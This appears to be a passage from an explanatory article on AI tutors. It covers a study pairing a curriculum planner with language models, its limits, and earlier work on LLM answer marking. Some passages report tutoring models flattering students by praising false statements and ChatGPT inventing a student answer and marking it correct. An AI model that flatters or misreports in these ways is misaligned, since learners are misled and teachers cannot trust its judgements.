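| Planner with TutorRL, a 7-billion-parameter tutoring model | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Planner with Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 23.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 3.3% | 77.1% |
| Random choice of concept, no dialogue | 28.3% | 90.6% |
| Fixed order, moving on after three good answers in a row, no dialogue | 41.7% | 84.6% |

The planner made a large difference. Late in a lesson, Gemini increasingly skipped to the final concept or gave output the software couldn't interpret, while the planner's choices stayed stable. When Tio and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini and Gemini the hidden numbers, both succeeded every time. The models could evidently follow the graph but had trouble working out from a long conversation what the student had mastered.

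But this test measures how well turns are allocated and reveals very little about teaching. The formula determines whether the simulated student gives a good answer, regardless of how well the tutor explains the material. That is how a program choosing concepts at random could beat GPT-5 mini. The planner was also trained on simulated students that followed the same formula, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have with real students.

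Tio and colleagues conclude that an explicit curriculum brings gains that using a larger model doesn't. Their results are suggestive, but the general models they tested alone were fast, inexpensive versions, not the largest available, and each had only 30 lessons. They acknowledge that the system still needs testing with human learners and may not work with more than 20 concepts. A year-long course would have far more, though a school could perhaps give each unit its own graph.

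### What the planner leaves to the model

The planner takes over deciding which concept to teach next and when to move on. Students can't change its decisions directly by arguing, because it receives only the graph and the counts. It resembles the cognitive tutors, which also chose exercises based on estimates of mastery.

The language model still writes the questions and explanations and judges the answers. If the planner selects diplomacy and the student asks about football, the planner does not stop the model from discussing it. The model can also explain diplomacy with facts from outside the course, or give away an answer that the student was supposed to work out.

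The language model's judgement of the answers matters most, because if it wrongly accepts one, the planner moves on too early. Tio and colleagues found that models trained to encourage students sometimes praise false statements, such as a claim that water freezes at 32 °C. A GPT-4.1 judge found nine such errors in about 23,000 words from TutorRL, the model in the most successful combination. Under England's standards, suppliers should avoid flattery, which could also disrupt the lesson plan here.

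The graph is also generated by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these experiments, so the concepts it includes as necessary for a topic may differ from those in a school's syllabus. A teacher could write the graph instead, or correct a generated one. The software could then completely restrict the planner to concepts the school had approved, while still letting it choose their order. The sentences about each concept would still need other limits.

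Stanford HAI's *How to Create Better Chatbot Conversations* (2021) describes Chirpy Cardinal, a social chatbot that combined scripted and generated replies. Its generated replies tended to drift off topic, so the developers allowed only a few in a row. A course tutor could similarly return to a written question every few turns, which would limit the length of digressions but not prevent them.

### Which tutoring tasks suit a language model

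In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Nye, Mee and Core had proposed a more cautious division of work in *Generative Large Language Models for Dialog-Based Tutoring*. They argued that tutoring requires more than answering a student's questions. An expert tutor also directs the conversation, asks questions, and knows how students typically misunderstand the subject. They considered ChatGPT closer to a reference librarian than to a tutor.

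They thought language models were better suited to marking short answers and drafting material for experts to review. A language model might solve a marking problem in their own tutor, OpenTutor. A lesson's author supplied one ideal answer for each concept, and a new lesson's classifier usually marked only 65 to 80% of answers correctly. Reaching 85% took work from about 20 to 25 students, marked by a teacher.

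Nye and colleagues gave ChatGPT the concepts for a lesson and asked which of them each student answer demonstrated. In a lesson on diodes, "it will burn out" shows that a student knows a diode can suffer damage, but not that it normally blocks current in one direction. ChatGPT often marked more than 80% correctly without any examples and tended to improve as the researchers gave it more, up to 15. The tests used only 20 answers for each of two lessons.

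It also made some strange mistakes. It once invented an extra student answer, "I'm not sure", and marked it correct. In another case, changing the label on a single example sharply reduced the share of correct answers it recognised. Nye and colleagues therefore recommended checking a model's output with other software before using it with learners. Tio and colleagues' planner depends on the same kind of marking, but uses the model's yes-or-no judgement without checking it.

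Their doubts about live tutoring were reasonable in 2023, when one study they cite found that experts accepted only 70% of ChatGPT's hints. They worried especially that a model, after one mistake, could produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer. They also expected to revise their views in light of later evidence, and the Harvard and Sierra Leone trials have since given some support to live tutoring.

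Reviewed material still has a strong case when a school cares most about staying within the syllabus. Before term, a model could draft 50 hints for the even-number exercise, including several for difficulties the teacher hadn't considered. After the teacher corrected and approved them, a language model would only have to match each student's question to the best hint. It could still choose a poor match, but the teacher would be responsible for the wording.
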